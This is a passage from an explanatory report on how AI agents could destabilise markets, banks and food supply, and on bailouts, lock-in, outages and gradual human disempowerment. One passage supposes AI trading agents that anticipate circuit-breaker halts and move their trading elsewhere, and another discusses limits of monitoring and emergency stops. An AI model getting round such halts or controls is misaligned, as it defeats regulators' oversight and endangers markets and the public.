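Milder losses reduced the problem. In one version, investors got 75 cents after a default instead of nothing, and slightly less in good times to keep the average the same. The agents then no longer redeemed when staying was clearly better. This arrangement resembles fairly priced insurance, so the result gives some support to the idea that a priced backstop could prevent needless runs. But the researchers suspect that the bias toward redeeming would eventually return with more training.

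The other group used a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which reasoned through a written description of the game. Default risk barely affected these agents, because they compared average payoffs. They also calculated almost exactly how many redemptions would make staying a mistake. But in the range where the right choice depends on what the others do, the agents disagreed, even though they were all copies of one model with the same instructions. Some expected everyone to stay, some expected everyone to play safe, and some assumed the others were equally likely to do either.

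This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that agents built on one model will all do the same thing. The agents' behavior depended heavily on the information they got. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, they all reasoned the same way, and the share that redeemed closely matched the theory.

Disagreement isn't necessarily safe, since a fund that loses half of its active investors still has to sell assets at a discount. The experiment tested only one language model, released in May 2025, and each copy made a single decision without communicating with the others. Agents that could watch each other's trades might settle on the same decision after a few rounds.

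### Shared models and shared rules

Shared rules might make agents act alike even if a shared model doesn't. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients. Each agent forms opinions about 20 large American companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades, and these trades move prices. Half of the agents hold fewer shares when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve their holdings once a client has lost more than 15%.

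Kohli based the simulation on real data where possible. It uses stock returns from 1990 to 2022 and takes the AI providers' market shares from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. In the standard case, agents hold 5% of the market.

A formula gives the number of independent investors that would produce the same variety of opinion as the agents, however many clients they serve:

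1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the fraction of an agent's opinion that depends on its client (0.4), ρ is the fraction of the rest that all AI models have in common (0.48), and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares (0.66). The result is about 2.0. Splitting the market equally among ten providers would lower H to 0.1 but raise the result only to about 3.1, because models from different companies agree so much.

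Having more providers did not make crashes milder. Kohli measured how far agents' trading pushed down the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The figure was about 1.4% in the standard case and practically the same with ten equal providers. If agents share the opinion that one company is better than another, they buy the first and sell the second, which has little effect on the market as a whole. The market falls when their risk rules require them all to hold fewer shares, and those rules react to the same price movements whichever model the agents use.

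Measures that made the rules less uniform did much better:

| Measure | Change in the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | About 0% |
| Trading over five days instead of at once | −24% |
| Varying the agents' risk rules | −52% |
| Capping agents' trading when it gets heavy | −27% to −59%, depending on the cap |
| Slower trading, varied rules and a moderate cap together | −63% |

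The combination had no measurable cost for clients. Using strong random noise to vary agents' opinions increased their trading costs and made the falls 12% worse.

Kohli also simulated past crises with agents added. With agents holding 10% of the market in 2020, the simulated index fell about 8.6 percentage points more than the 40% it lost without them. The combined measures cut the extra fall to 2.5 points. In the slower crisis of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the lowest point was slightly higher than without them. These results suggest that agents are mainly a danger in fast crashes.

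Having several providers helps when one of them goes wrong. Kohli fed false bad news to the agents of a single provider. Prices fell by about 1.05% when that provider had 80% of the market, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider's agents, prices fell by slightly more than 1.2% in both cases.

Using different models would protect the grocers against a faulty update but not against a spiral of milk orders. If every agent doubles its order when stocks fall below two days' supply, it hardly matters which companies' models the agents run on. Setting that limit at one day for some shops and three for others would help more. Spreading orders over five days would probably be a bad idea for fresh food.

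The percentages could be far off for real markets. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models, and there isn't yet large-scale data on how real agents trade. The simulation also leaves out investors who might notice the agents' forced selling. They could soften a crash by buying the cheap shares, or make it worse by selling ahead of the agents.

### How failure can pass from agent to agent

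Agents can also fail because they deal with each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, describes a threshold that determines whether such a failure dies out or spreads widely.

Suppose each agent that accepts a false price passes it on to ten others, each of which has an 8% chance of believing it. On average, the first agent misleads 0.8 others, who mislead 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five agents including the first. If the chance rises to 12%, each agent misleads an average of 1.2 others, and because that average is above one, the error can spread through much of the market. Dividing the market into sections so that each agent dealt with only six others would lower the average to 0.72, even with the higher chance, and the error would die out after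 reaching three or four agents on average.

Kohli applies the same arithmetic to selling. If every 1% fall in prices sets off sales that lower them by another 0.5%, an initial 1% fall grows to 2%. If the sales lower prices by another 0.8%, it grows to 5%. In the full simulation, however, each extra sale moved prices by less than the one before, so cascades died out. The effects of a false price passed between purchasing agents might not shrink in this way.

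Dividing up the market doesn't help if all the agents depend on one faulty model, because the fault can make them all fail at once without spreading from one to another. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year and fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year and others can take over their work. If they fail together because they share a model, all 1,000 stop in about one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but adding another 1,000 agents that use the same model wouldn't make them less likely to all fail together.

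Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators must limit dependence on any single model before a failure. Kohli replies that this wouldn't prevent market-wide selling, and that regulators should focus on synchronised rules. Both can be right, because a faulty model and a wave of automatic selling are different failures. A faulty model is probably the bigger worry for purchasing agents, since it could stop their orders altogether.

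The monograph also argues that no monitoring or emergency stop can lower the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The proof relies mostly on the assumption that nobody can intercept the harmful action in time. That assumption fits a stablecoin payment that becomes final in seconds, but not a large food order that the market holds for a few hours before confirming. The monograph's numbers are only illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call matching them to real data the central open problem.

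### Bank runs in minutes

Barr warned in November that AI agents could speed up bank runs. Until now, customers have had to notice trouble and move their money themselves. An agent could spot a sign of weakness, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and transfer the money immediately. A run could then take only minutes, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). The article also reports that about 87% of respondents in the Fed's Financial Stability Report named AI as a major risk.

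Others think bank runs by AI agents are unlikely for now. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical obstacles and customers' inertia. Banks can also refuse instructions from an agent that can't prove it has permission. Barr wants agents to get explicit, verifiable consent for specific actions, and technical limits on what they can do.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank shows how little time authorities can have to act. Barr told Congress in 2023 that customers were set to withdraw another $100 billion the day after $40 billion left. The weekend gave regulators time to arrange a guarantee, because most large payments stop when banks close. The Fed's instant payment service, FedNow, runs around the clock, as do stablecoins. If agents could move large deposits at any hour, officials would lose the pause that made the 2023 rescue possible.

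Deposit insurance gives most households little reason to flee a weak bank, but they can still gain by moving to one that pays more interest. A household with $20,000 in an account that pays 0.5% would gain $700 a year by switching to one that pays 4%. Many people never switch, which gives banks cheap, stable funding. If AI agents moved deposits automatically, many banks could lose this funding at once, even if nobody panicked.

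This would be a banking crisis caused by agents, not the collapse of an agent market. Governments would have strong reasons to protect depositors, but they could do so without saving the companies that run the agents, and might restrict those companies instead.

The distinction also matters for judging Korinek's 2025 forecast that the next crash might come from the agent economy. Agents' purchases and stablecoin payments are still far too small to cause a crash by themselves. Agents that control people's existing savings could do much more damage, even before the agent economy grows large. But even Kohli's replay of 2020 assumed that agents held a tenth of the stock market, and Barr says autonomous trading by generative AI isn't yet widespread.

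### If agents can predict a rescue

Danielsson and Uthemann's formal model has no central bank, so the agents in it can't anticipate a rescue. In their policy discussion, they argue that a central bank may be too slow if it has to decide what to do during an AI-driven crisis. They say it should therefore set up lending that starts automatically, for example once prices have fallen by a certain amount. Agents that knew about this lending would have no reason to join a run that paid off only if prices fell further.

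In this argument, expecting a rescue prevents the crisis, whereas in collective moral hazard it encourages the risks that lead to one. Both effects can operate, because they occur at different times. A small extension of the model shows how they might offset each other. In the earlier example, half the traders are AI agents, and the market collapses when its resilience is below 0.40. If the central bank automatically replaces the money that the first tenth of traders withdraw, the threshold drops to 0.30, the same as with only humans. But if traders feel safer and borrow more, and this lowers the market's resilience by 0.10, the market is as likely to collapse as before, and the public now has money at stake.

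The model starts when the shock hits, so it can't be used to estimate how much more traders would borrow beforehand. Charging a high interest rate on the automatic loans, as Bagehot recommended, would reduce the temptation to borrow more. An automatic system would also make it easier to keep the rate high, since officials couldn't lower it during a panic without changing the published rules.

Without published rules, agents would have to guess how authorities would respond to a failure. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that officials like to keep their plans vague and often don't know what they would do, so an AI can't learn from past data how they will react. This may overstate the uncertainty, because language models are trained on plenty of text about the rescues of 2008 and 2023, and an agent could reasonably infer that governments tend to protect bank depositors. It would have much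 less evidence about how governments would treat a failing company that ran purchasing agents.

Agents might also learn to get around the authorities' defences. Danielsson and Uthemann think that circuit breakers, which have worked against simpler trading programs, could fail against AI that anticipates a halt and moves its trading elsewhere. They propose that regulators build their own AI systems, which could query private firms' systems about how they would respond to a planned intervention. The answers might be unreliable, because a firm that wanted help would have reason to exaggerate how badly its agents would react without it.

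Automatic lending would do little for the grocers if their agents had stopped working, since the suppliers would still have no orders. Breeden asks whether banks need a way to take over each other's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine arranged with its "Power Banking" programme in 2022, and that idea fits the grocers' case better. For purchasing agents, it might mean a rival system that already holds each shop's usual order and can place it within minutes. The rival system would have to run on a different model and use different ordering rules, or it could fail along with the system it was meant to replace.

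## What bank bailouts did to risk-taking and market power

A public rescue does limited harm if the company repays the money and takes no more risk than before. The last two links in the chain assume that rescued firms instead grow careless and become too important to remove. Nobody has rescued an agent market yet, so the best evidence comes from banks, which governments have rescued often enough for economists to measure the effects. This evidence supports the claim about risk-taking fairly well, but the claim about entrenchment is harder to prove.

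### What an expected rescue is worth

If lenders think the government will save a bank, they charge it less than its risks justify. The difference is an implicit subsidy, which taxpayers provide without anyone voting for it. The International Monetary Fund, or IMF (2014), writes the extra interest that lenders demand for a bank's risk as

q × [pS + (1 − p)L]

Here q is the chance that the bank gets into trouble, p is the chance of a rescue if it does, and S and L are the lenders' losses with and without a rescue.

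Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of getting into trouble each year. If it does, its lenders lose 60% of their money without a rescue and nothing with one. Lenders who expect no rescue demand an extra 1.2% in annual interest to cover their expected loss. If they think there is a 50% chance of a rescue, they demand only 0.6%, so the bank's borrowing rate falls by 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points.

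The simplest way to look for this subsidy is to compare what large and small banks pay to borrow, but this can miss the subsidy if protected banks take more risk. Suppose the protected bank responds by doubling its risk to 4%. Its lenders would demand 2.4% without hope of a rescue, but with it they demand 1.2%, so the subsidy has doubled. The comparison shows no subsidy, because a careful bank with no protection also pays 1.2%. On this simple comparison, the IMF found that big US banks had no advantage for most of the decade to 2013, which has led some people to claim that the subsidy is negligible.

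The IMF preferred two other methods. One compares the actual price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against a borrower's default, with an estimate of what they would cost if no rescue were possible. The IMF based this estimate on share prices, which mostly reflect a bank's chance of getting into trouble, because shareholders usually lose everything when a bank fails, even if the government protects its lenders. The other method uses credit ratings, in which agencies grade a bank's own strength separately from the support it might get from the state. The IMF converted the boost that this potential support gives the overall rating into a saving on interest.

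| Region | Saving on borrowing in 2013 (basis points) | Value to the largest banks, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 25–60 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 20–60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 60–90 | $90–300 billion |

The ranges are too wide to rely on any single figure. By 2013 the subsidy in the United States was far below its 2009 peak, mostly because banks had become safer, which lowered q. Investors still expected the government to rescue a big bank in trouble, and for US banks that expectation seemed even stronger than before the crisis.

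### Whether protected banks took more risk

Governments rescue banks that are in trouble, so rescued banks look riskier than others even if rescues have no effect on behaviour. Researchers have found several ways around this problem.

*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) found that German banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often. From 1995 to 2006, about 8% of banks were in distress on average. Roughly three-quarters of those got new capital, and the rest had to merge with healthier banks. Dam and Koetter estimated each bank's chance of rescue using regional conditions, such as local politics, that should affect rescues but not a bank's lending. An increase in the expected chance of rescue from one standard deviation below average to one above raised the chance of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

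The estimated effect varies somewhat with how it is calculated. The working paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), put the rise at 6.2% to 9.9%. The method would exaggerate moral hazard if local politicians who favour rescues also press banks to lend to weak local firms.

The money for these rescues came from insurance funds run by the banking associations. Moral hazard can therefore appear even when an industry pays for its own rescues, so a fund shared by agent operators could create it too. The working paper also compared ways supervisors had tried to discipline banks. Warnings did not reduce moral hazard. Penalties reduced it, and action aimed directly at a bank's managers, which could include dismissing them, reduced it more.

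*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) studies what happened when German savings banks lost their long-standing state guarantee. Commercial banks had complained that the guarantee was unfair competition, and in July 2001 the European Union made Germany abolish it. No crisis had prompted the change. The savings banks were also small, with average assets of €1.8 billion, so their lenders had little reason to think they were too big to fail once the guarantee ended.

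The researchers studied the accounts of more than 87,000 businesses that borrowed from 452 savings banks between 1996 and 2006. Once the guarantee was set to end, the banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. In the 2012 version by Gropp and colleagues, the average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, improved by 7.7%. The average loan shrank by 17.5%, and borrowers paid 88 basis points more in interest. Their summary on VoxEU gives smaller effects, with loans 13% smaller and interest 57 basis points higher. Other German banks, which had never had the guarantee, didn't change in this way.

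In theory, a guarantee could make a bank take either more or less risk. Cheap borrowing makes a bank more profitable, so its owners have more to lose if it fails, which could make them more careful. *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* finds support for this idea in the same event, reporting that the savings banks took more risk after 2001 because their borrowing costs rose and their business became less valuable. Both results could be right, since a bank can pick safer customers and still become more fragile if its profits fall. Gropp and his coauthors have more direct evidence on lending itself, because they could see the borrowers' accounts.

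Germany also phased out the guarantee slowly. New debt issued until July 2005 was still guaranteed if it came due by the end of 2015. The Landesbanken, larger state-owned banks that the study left out, borrowed heavily during this period, and several needed rescuing a few years later. If a government announces the end of a backstop long in advance, firms may take more risk while it lasts.

During the financial crisis, the US Treasury put $205 billion into American banks through the Capital Purchase Program. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, compared banks whose applications the government approved with similar banks that it turned down. The approved banks didn't lend noticeably more, but they lent to riskier borrowers. In the paper's 2012 version, their likelihood of granting mortgages that were large for the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points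 relative to the rejected banks. The approved banks also moved money from Treasury bonds into riskier securities.

These banks looked safer because their capital rose by 13.6% relative to their assets, compared with the rejected banks, but their estimated default risk rose by 21.4%. The rules behind the official capital ratios treated safe and risky mortgages much alike, so a bank could replace safe mortgages with risky ones without alarming its regulator.

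Some banks were approved for bailout money but never took it, and their risk-taking increased about as much as that of banks that did. So the increase probably came more from the news that the government considered a bank worth saving than from the money or its conditions. Banks that later repaid the Treasury didn't become noticeably more cautious.

Officials may have approved banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by matching similar banks and by using banks' connections to members of Congress's finance committees, which affected approval but presumably not loan quality. Their study excluded the largest banks, as Esade's *Risky business* points out, although nine big institutions received $125 billion of the $205 billion. Esade describes a later study, covering 1980 to 2014, that also found bailouts encouraged risk-taking.

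### Whether the rescues entrenched the big banks

The largest US banks came out of the crisis larger. The ten biggest held about 53% of bank assets in 2007 (Federal Reserve, *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2007*, 2007) and 61% by March 2012 (Dallas Fed, *Secure financial system requires breaking up biggest banks*, 2012). The five biggest made 42% of all bank loans in 2013, up from 38% before the crisis (Fortune, *By every measure the big banks are bigger*, 2013).

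But the ten biggest had held only about 20% in 1990. Their share grew by nearly two percentage points a year before the crisis and about as fast afterwards, if the two sources count in the same way. The growth then seems to have stopped or reversed. The Dallas Fed's *2011 Annual Report* put the share of the five biggest at 52% in 2010, while Fohlin and Jaremski (2023) calculate 45.2% for 2019 from different data. Small banks have kept disappearing. The number of insured banks fell from 8,534 in 2007 to 4,336 at the end of 2025, according to the FDIC's *Statistics At A Glance*, but that decline also began long before 2008.

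The rescues contributed to the biggest banks' growth in at least one way: the authorities often dealt with a failing bank by helping a bigger one to buy it. In 2008 JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, all with some official support. Regulators closed Washington Mutual rather than bailing it out. Its owners and many of its lenders lost their money, and its customers had a working bank the next morning, but this orderly closure still made one of the country's biggest banks bigger. In 2023 JPMorgan bought another failed bank, First Republic, although it already held more than 10% of US deposits. The law normally forbids such purchases above that level but makes an exception for failing banks.

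On May 6, 2010, a few hours after the flash crash, the Senate voted 61 to 33 against an amendment by Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman that would have shrunk the largest banks. It would have barred any bank from holding more than 10% of the country's insured deposits, or from owing more than 2% of GDP on top of its deposits. Brown pointed out that the six largest banks had assets worth more than 63% of GDP (Calhoun 2010, *Wall Street Reform*).

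Wall Street had strongly opposed the amendment, so its defeat could be a sign of the banks' political power. But Senator Mark Warner made a respectable case against it in the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Text of Amendments* (2010). He argued that reckless risks and connections between firms, not size alone, had caused the trouble in 2008, and that the main bill already let regulators break up a bank that couldn't show how to close itself. His argument is close to Farhi and Tirole's finding that breaking up big banks may not help. Senator Judd Gregg asked whether McDonald's and Walmart would be broken up next.

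Governments instead tried to make big banks safer and easier to close. The largest must now hold extra capital, plan for their own failure, and issue debt that takes losses if they fail. The capital ratios of the most important global banks have doubled since 2011, according to Investment Executive's *Big banks bolstered by reforms*. The Financial Stability Board (2021), an international body of financial authorities, concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard, but said its evidence was indirect because few banks had gone through the new procedures for failing banks.

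The draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) found that big banks' borrowing advantage had shrunk since 2012 but was still at least as large as before the crisis. Rating agencies in several countries had stopped assuming that the state would step in. But the average global bank still had more than a thousand subsidiaries in over 40 jurisdictions, and nobody could be sure of closing a bank like that in a weekend. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, Hellwig (2021) objected that the Board had taken too narrow a view of capital. A bank with plenty of capital doesn't have to sell assets or cut its lending after a loss, so it does less damage to everyone else.

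Rules can also weaken as the memory of a crisis fades. Better Markets' *Key Questions for Prudential Regulators* (2026) accuses three senior US bank regulators of carrying out the policies the largest banks want. Better Markets campaigns for stricter regulation, so the accusation represents one side of the debate.

### Credit Suisse

The new procedures were tested in March 2023, when customers were rushing to withdraw their money from Credit Suisse. The bank was on the official list of the world's most important banks, it had more capital than the rules required, and the Swiss regulator considered the plan for closing it ready to use. Officials decided not to use the plan because they feared it would set off a wider crisis.

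The Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered very large emergency loans, some of them with a government guarantee. Credit Suisse's shareholders got very little and had no vote on the sale. Holders of about 16 billion francs of its bonds, which were designed to absorb losses, got nothing, although a Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that wiping out the bonds had been unlawful.

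UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023 without having used it, so taxpayers came out ahead. But Switzerland now has one giant bank instead of two, and its assets are worth about twice the country's annual output. If UBS got into trouble, no other Swiss bank would be big enough to buy it. The government proposed in 2025 that UBS hold up to about $26 billion more capital, and UBS objected. The rescue is the clearest case of one that made the next harder to refuse, even though its terms were harsh on the rescued bank's owners.

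### Rescues that went better

US taxpayers made money on the Capital Purchase Program, which returned about $227 billion on the $205 billion invested, but that doesn't mean the banks paid a fair price. In September 2008, the investor Warren Buffett put $5 billion into Goldman Sachs at a 10% annual dividend. A few weeks later, the Treasury asked Goldman and the other banks for only 5%. The biggest banks hurried to repay, partly to escape the limits on executives' pay, which suggests that they found the conditions burdensome.

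The Royal Bank of Scotland is a better counterexample to entrenchment. Britain put £45.5 billion into the bank, ended up owning more than 80% of it, and replaced its chief executive. The bank then sold or closed much of its business over several years, and its assets fell from about £2.2 trillion to about £700 billion. The government sold its last shares in 2025, at a loss of roughly £10 billion. Taxpayers did worse than in the American programme, but the rescue hardly made the bank harder to remove, because it left the bank so much smaller.

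### What would carry over to agent operators

The subsidy on borrowing would matter much less to a company that rents out purchasing agents than to a bank. Banks run mostly on borrowed money, so even 15 basis points can be worth billions. An operator with $100 million of debt would save $150,000 a year at the American rate and $900,000 at the top of the euro-area range. The backup in the invented example costs $2 million, so cheaper loans alone wouldn't justify skipping it and risking a failure that needs a rescue. The owners would also have to expect the state to spare them most of the $30 million loss. A model provider with $100 billion of debt is more like a bank, since the same rates would save it $150 million to $900 million a year.

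Lenders to companies outside finance may also be slower to count on a rescue. Hett and Schmidt examined whether the prices of US companies' debt and shares continued to reflect each company's own risk during the crisis. At financial firms, this link weakened after the rescue of Bear Stearns and almost disappeared after Lehman failed, when governments stepped in across the industry. They found no comparable effect at non-financial firms, even though the US government also bailed out two carmakers. An operator's lenders would probably not count on a rescue until the operator or a close rival had benefited from one. The bank studies are a better guide to companies that hold agents' money, such as stablecoin issuers, because these companies are more like banks.

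Firms other than banks could also satisfy a rule while taking more risk. If regulators required the grocers' operator to keep a second AI model, the operator could choose a cheap one from the same provider, which would pass an inspection and then fail on the same day as the first. A better test would be for regulators to switch off the main model without warning and check whether the orders still arrived.

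Rescues could also concentrate this market, as they did banking. A rival is the quickest replacement for a failed operator, and moving the grocers to it would fill the shelves without a bailout. But if it were the only rival left, the region would be like Switzerland, with nobody to take over the next time. A government could reduce this danger by dividing the grocers among several buyers, if several remained, or by paying to keep the failed operator's service running until a new company could take it on.

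Dam and Koetter's finding about managers should apply to agent operators too, since people who run software companies presumably also want to keep their jobs. But bank supervisors can legally remove managers, and no authority has comparable powers over an ordinary agent operator. A government would have to make the managers' departure a condition of its help, and insist on it while the shops were running out of food.

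## Whether dependence makes shutdown politically costly

A country could get stuck with a harmful agent market even if it had never rescued one. If grocers have dismissed their buyers and suppliers no longer take orders by phone, a minister who shuts down the ordering agents will empty the shops. How much political trouble this causes the minister depends on what the shutdown involves.

Halting a system means stopping it until someone fixes the fault, which requires a stopgap for a few days. Replacing it means moving its users to another system that does the same job, which requires a good rival. Abolishing it means ending that way of doing the job, so that people would have to order the food themselves again, and this requires a society that can manage without agents.

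### How a system becomes hard to remove

Some technologies get better as more people use them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that small chance events can then lock an economy into one technology, even if another would have been better.

Suppose grocers choose one after another, in random order, between two ordering systems, A and B. Half prefer A by 4 points, and half prefer B by 4 points. Each existing user makes a system worth 0.1 points more, because more suppliers connect to it. At first, every grocer chooses the system they prefer. Eventually, chance puts one system more than 40 users ahead. That lead is worth more than 4 points, which outweighs any grocer's preference, so every later grocer chooses that system.

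Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies don't easily undo this. A grocer who prefers B needs a subsidy of more than 6 points to choose it when A is 100 users ahead, and more than 16 when A is 200 ahead. Expectations can make the problem worse, because a grocer who thinks A will win has a reason to join it early.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this happens often. They examined the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that its rivals were better. They also argued that if an alternative is much better, somebody can profit by organising the switch. Railway companies in the American South organised one in 1886, when their tracks were 3.5 inches wider than most Northern tracks. Over about two days, their crews moved one rail three inches inwards on more than 11,000 miles of line. This brought the tracks close enough to the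 Northern width for Northern trains to use them.

Shoppers don't seem locked into any one agent yet, judging by the rapid rise of Meta's Muse. Most agents also buy through ordinary web pages, so having more users gives an agent little advantage.

Lock-in to agents in general is a bigger worry. Suppose a dairy supplies 200 shops and keeps a clerk to take telephone orders as long as at least 50 of them order that way. When the 151st shop switches to agents, the dairy closes the line, and the other 49 have to switch too. A shop that later wants to go back has to find 49 others willing to return at the same time.

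Politics can protect a system that most people would be better off without. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Olson's *Collective Action* (2008) explains that everyone in a large group gains from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, and that one person's help makes almost no difference. Suppose an agent market costs two million shoppers $5 each a year in higher prices and earns four operators $1 million each, for a net harm of $6 million a year. An operator might well spend $300,000 on lobbyists to protect its income, but few shoppers would give up an evening to save $5.

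Shoppers who ignore a $5 loss would notice if a sudden shutdown emptied their local shops. Millions of people would be angry about the shutdown, and their opposition would help the operators, who would not have had to organize it.

Human skill can also fade. Before four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool. The drop appeared within months, but the researchers didn't run a controlled trial, so something else may have caused part of it.

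The loss of human skills can start before agents can do the work well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If a 20-year-old expects agents to do all the food buying in ten years, she has little reason to train as a buyer, and a grocer who expects the same has little reason to pay for her training. Grocers then need the agents because too few people are trained as buyers.

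### An invented example of delay

How these pressures affect a government depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Take the invented market above, with its net harm of $6 million a year. Suppose shutting it down would cost $20 million now, and each year of delay adds $10 million to that cost as more buyers leave and more telephone lines close. A government that looks four years ahead counts $24 million of avoided harm, while one that looks ten years ahead counts $60 million.

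| Years of delay | Cost of shutdown | Looks 4 years ahead | Looks 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | Acts | Acts |
| 1 | $30 million | Doesn't act | Acts |
| 2 | $40 million | Doesn't act | Acts |
| 3 | $50 million | Doesn't act | Acts |
| 4 | $60 million | Doesn't act | Breaks even |

The short-sighted government has one year to act, and it may spend it waiting for better evidence. Elections could make it even more short-sighted. If a government has three years left and cares only about its current term, it counts $18 million in benefits and won't pay $20 million even today.

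The result depends on the cost growing while the harm stays the same. If the harm rose to $9 million next year and officials expected it to stay there, the four-year government would weigh $36 million in harm against a cost of $30 million, and it would act. Measures that preserve a fallback, such as regular telephone-ordering drills, also give the government more time to act. If they limited the yearly rise in cost to $3 million, the four-year government could still act next year, when the cost would be $23 million.

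### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state without a crisis, a rescue or any AI system trying to seize power. This is a much larger worry than one market working badly.

Their argument starts with why these institutions serve people. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions need people. Firms need workers, whose wages pay for most of what firms sell, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

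Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, including which investments to make and, as with the grocers, which suppliers to use. A firm that checks every decision will be slower than its rivals. AI systems are also cheap to copy, while a human expert takes years to train, and employers face taxes and labour rules that don't apply to software. As AI does more of the work, less money goes to workers, so they also lose influence as customers.

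The state's dependence on citizens weakens in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded state to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can give less attention to their citizens. They add that fixing one institution can put more strain on another. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend for their living on a state that no longer needed them for revenue.

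The revenue argument has some support from American history. Around 1910, taxes on alcohol supplied roughly 30% of federal revenue. Congress proposed Prohibition in 1917, after a new income tax had made that money easier to do without, and the need for revenue during the Depression helped bring about repeal in 1933. In the invented example, suppose half of the operators' $4 million goes to the state in tax. If officials give this revenue extra weight because they would have to replace it, and so subtract $2 million a year from the avoided harm, the four-year government counts only $16 million and never acts.

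Norway weakens Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states. Its government gets a large share of its revenue from oil and gas, yet the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in who pays for them. However, Norway still needs its people to work, so it doesn't test the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues most, in which the state no longer needs them to.

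Another criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. A bad enough failure could break that pattern by frightening grocers into rehiring buyers, but it could also reinforce the pattern if the government responded with a rescue. Kulveit and colleagues say little in their paper about which is more likely, since their scenario doesn't require a crash.

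People might also notice what was happening and use their votes, savings and AI advisers to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics, and that countries that limit their use of AI will fall behind others. The second reply is much stronger for armies than for grocers. Corner shops don't compete with shops abroad, so a country could require every grocer to keep a human buyer without putting any of them at a competitive disadvantage, though food would cost a little more.

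The paper offers mechanisms and analogies with few measurements, but it suggests some useful things to measure, including how much AI systems spend without supervision. A government could use that figure to estimate how fast the cost of a shutdown was rising.

### Two sudden outages

Accidental outages give some idea of the harm an abrupt shutdown could do. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one by one. Hospitals postponed operations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost a total of $5.4 billion.

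Those 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Their failure did so much damage because airlines, banks and hospitals owned many of them. A government that looked only at an agent system's market share could badly underestimate how much damage turning it off would do.

The October 2025 cloud outage that hit many financial firms began at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Two automated programs that maintained address records for a database service interfered with each other and left one record blank, so other software could no longer find the database. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and affected payment apps, messaging services, British banks and the UK's tax authority.

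Customers stayed with both CrowdStrike and AWS after their outages, and neither company needed a public rescue to keep its market position. A few months after its outage, CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, and its sales for that financial year rose by 29%. AWS's sales grew 24% year over year in the last quarter of 2025, faster than in the previous quarter.

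These sales figures are consistent with entrenchment, but also with customer satisfaction. A hospital might renew its CrowdStrike contract because changing security software is very difficult, or because the product stops many attacks and has failed badly only once. CrowdStrike also offered customers generous terms after the outage, and demand for AI drove much of AWS's growth. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they are evidence against the hope that one frightening failure will lead people to reduce their dependence without being required to.

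A planned halt should cost less than an accidental one of the same length, since officials can give notice and choose a quiet day. But it may well do them more political damage. After the CrowdStrike outage, Delta's chief executive blamed CrowdStrike and Microsoft. If a regulator had ordered the same computers shut down, stranded passengers would have blamed the regulator.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

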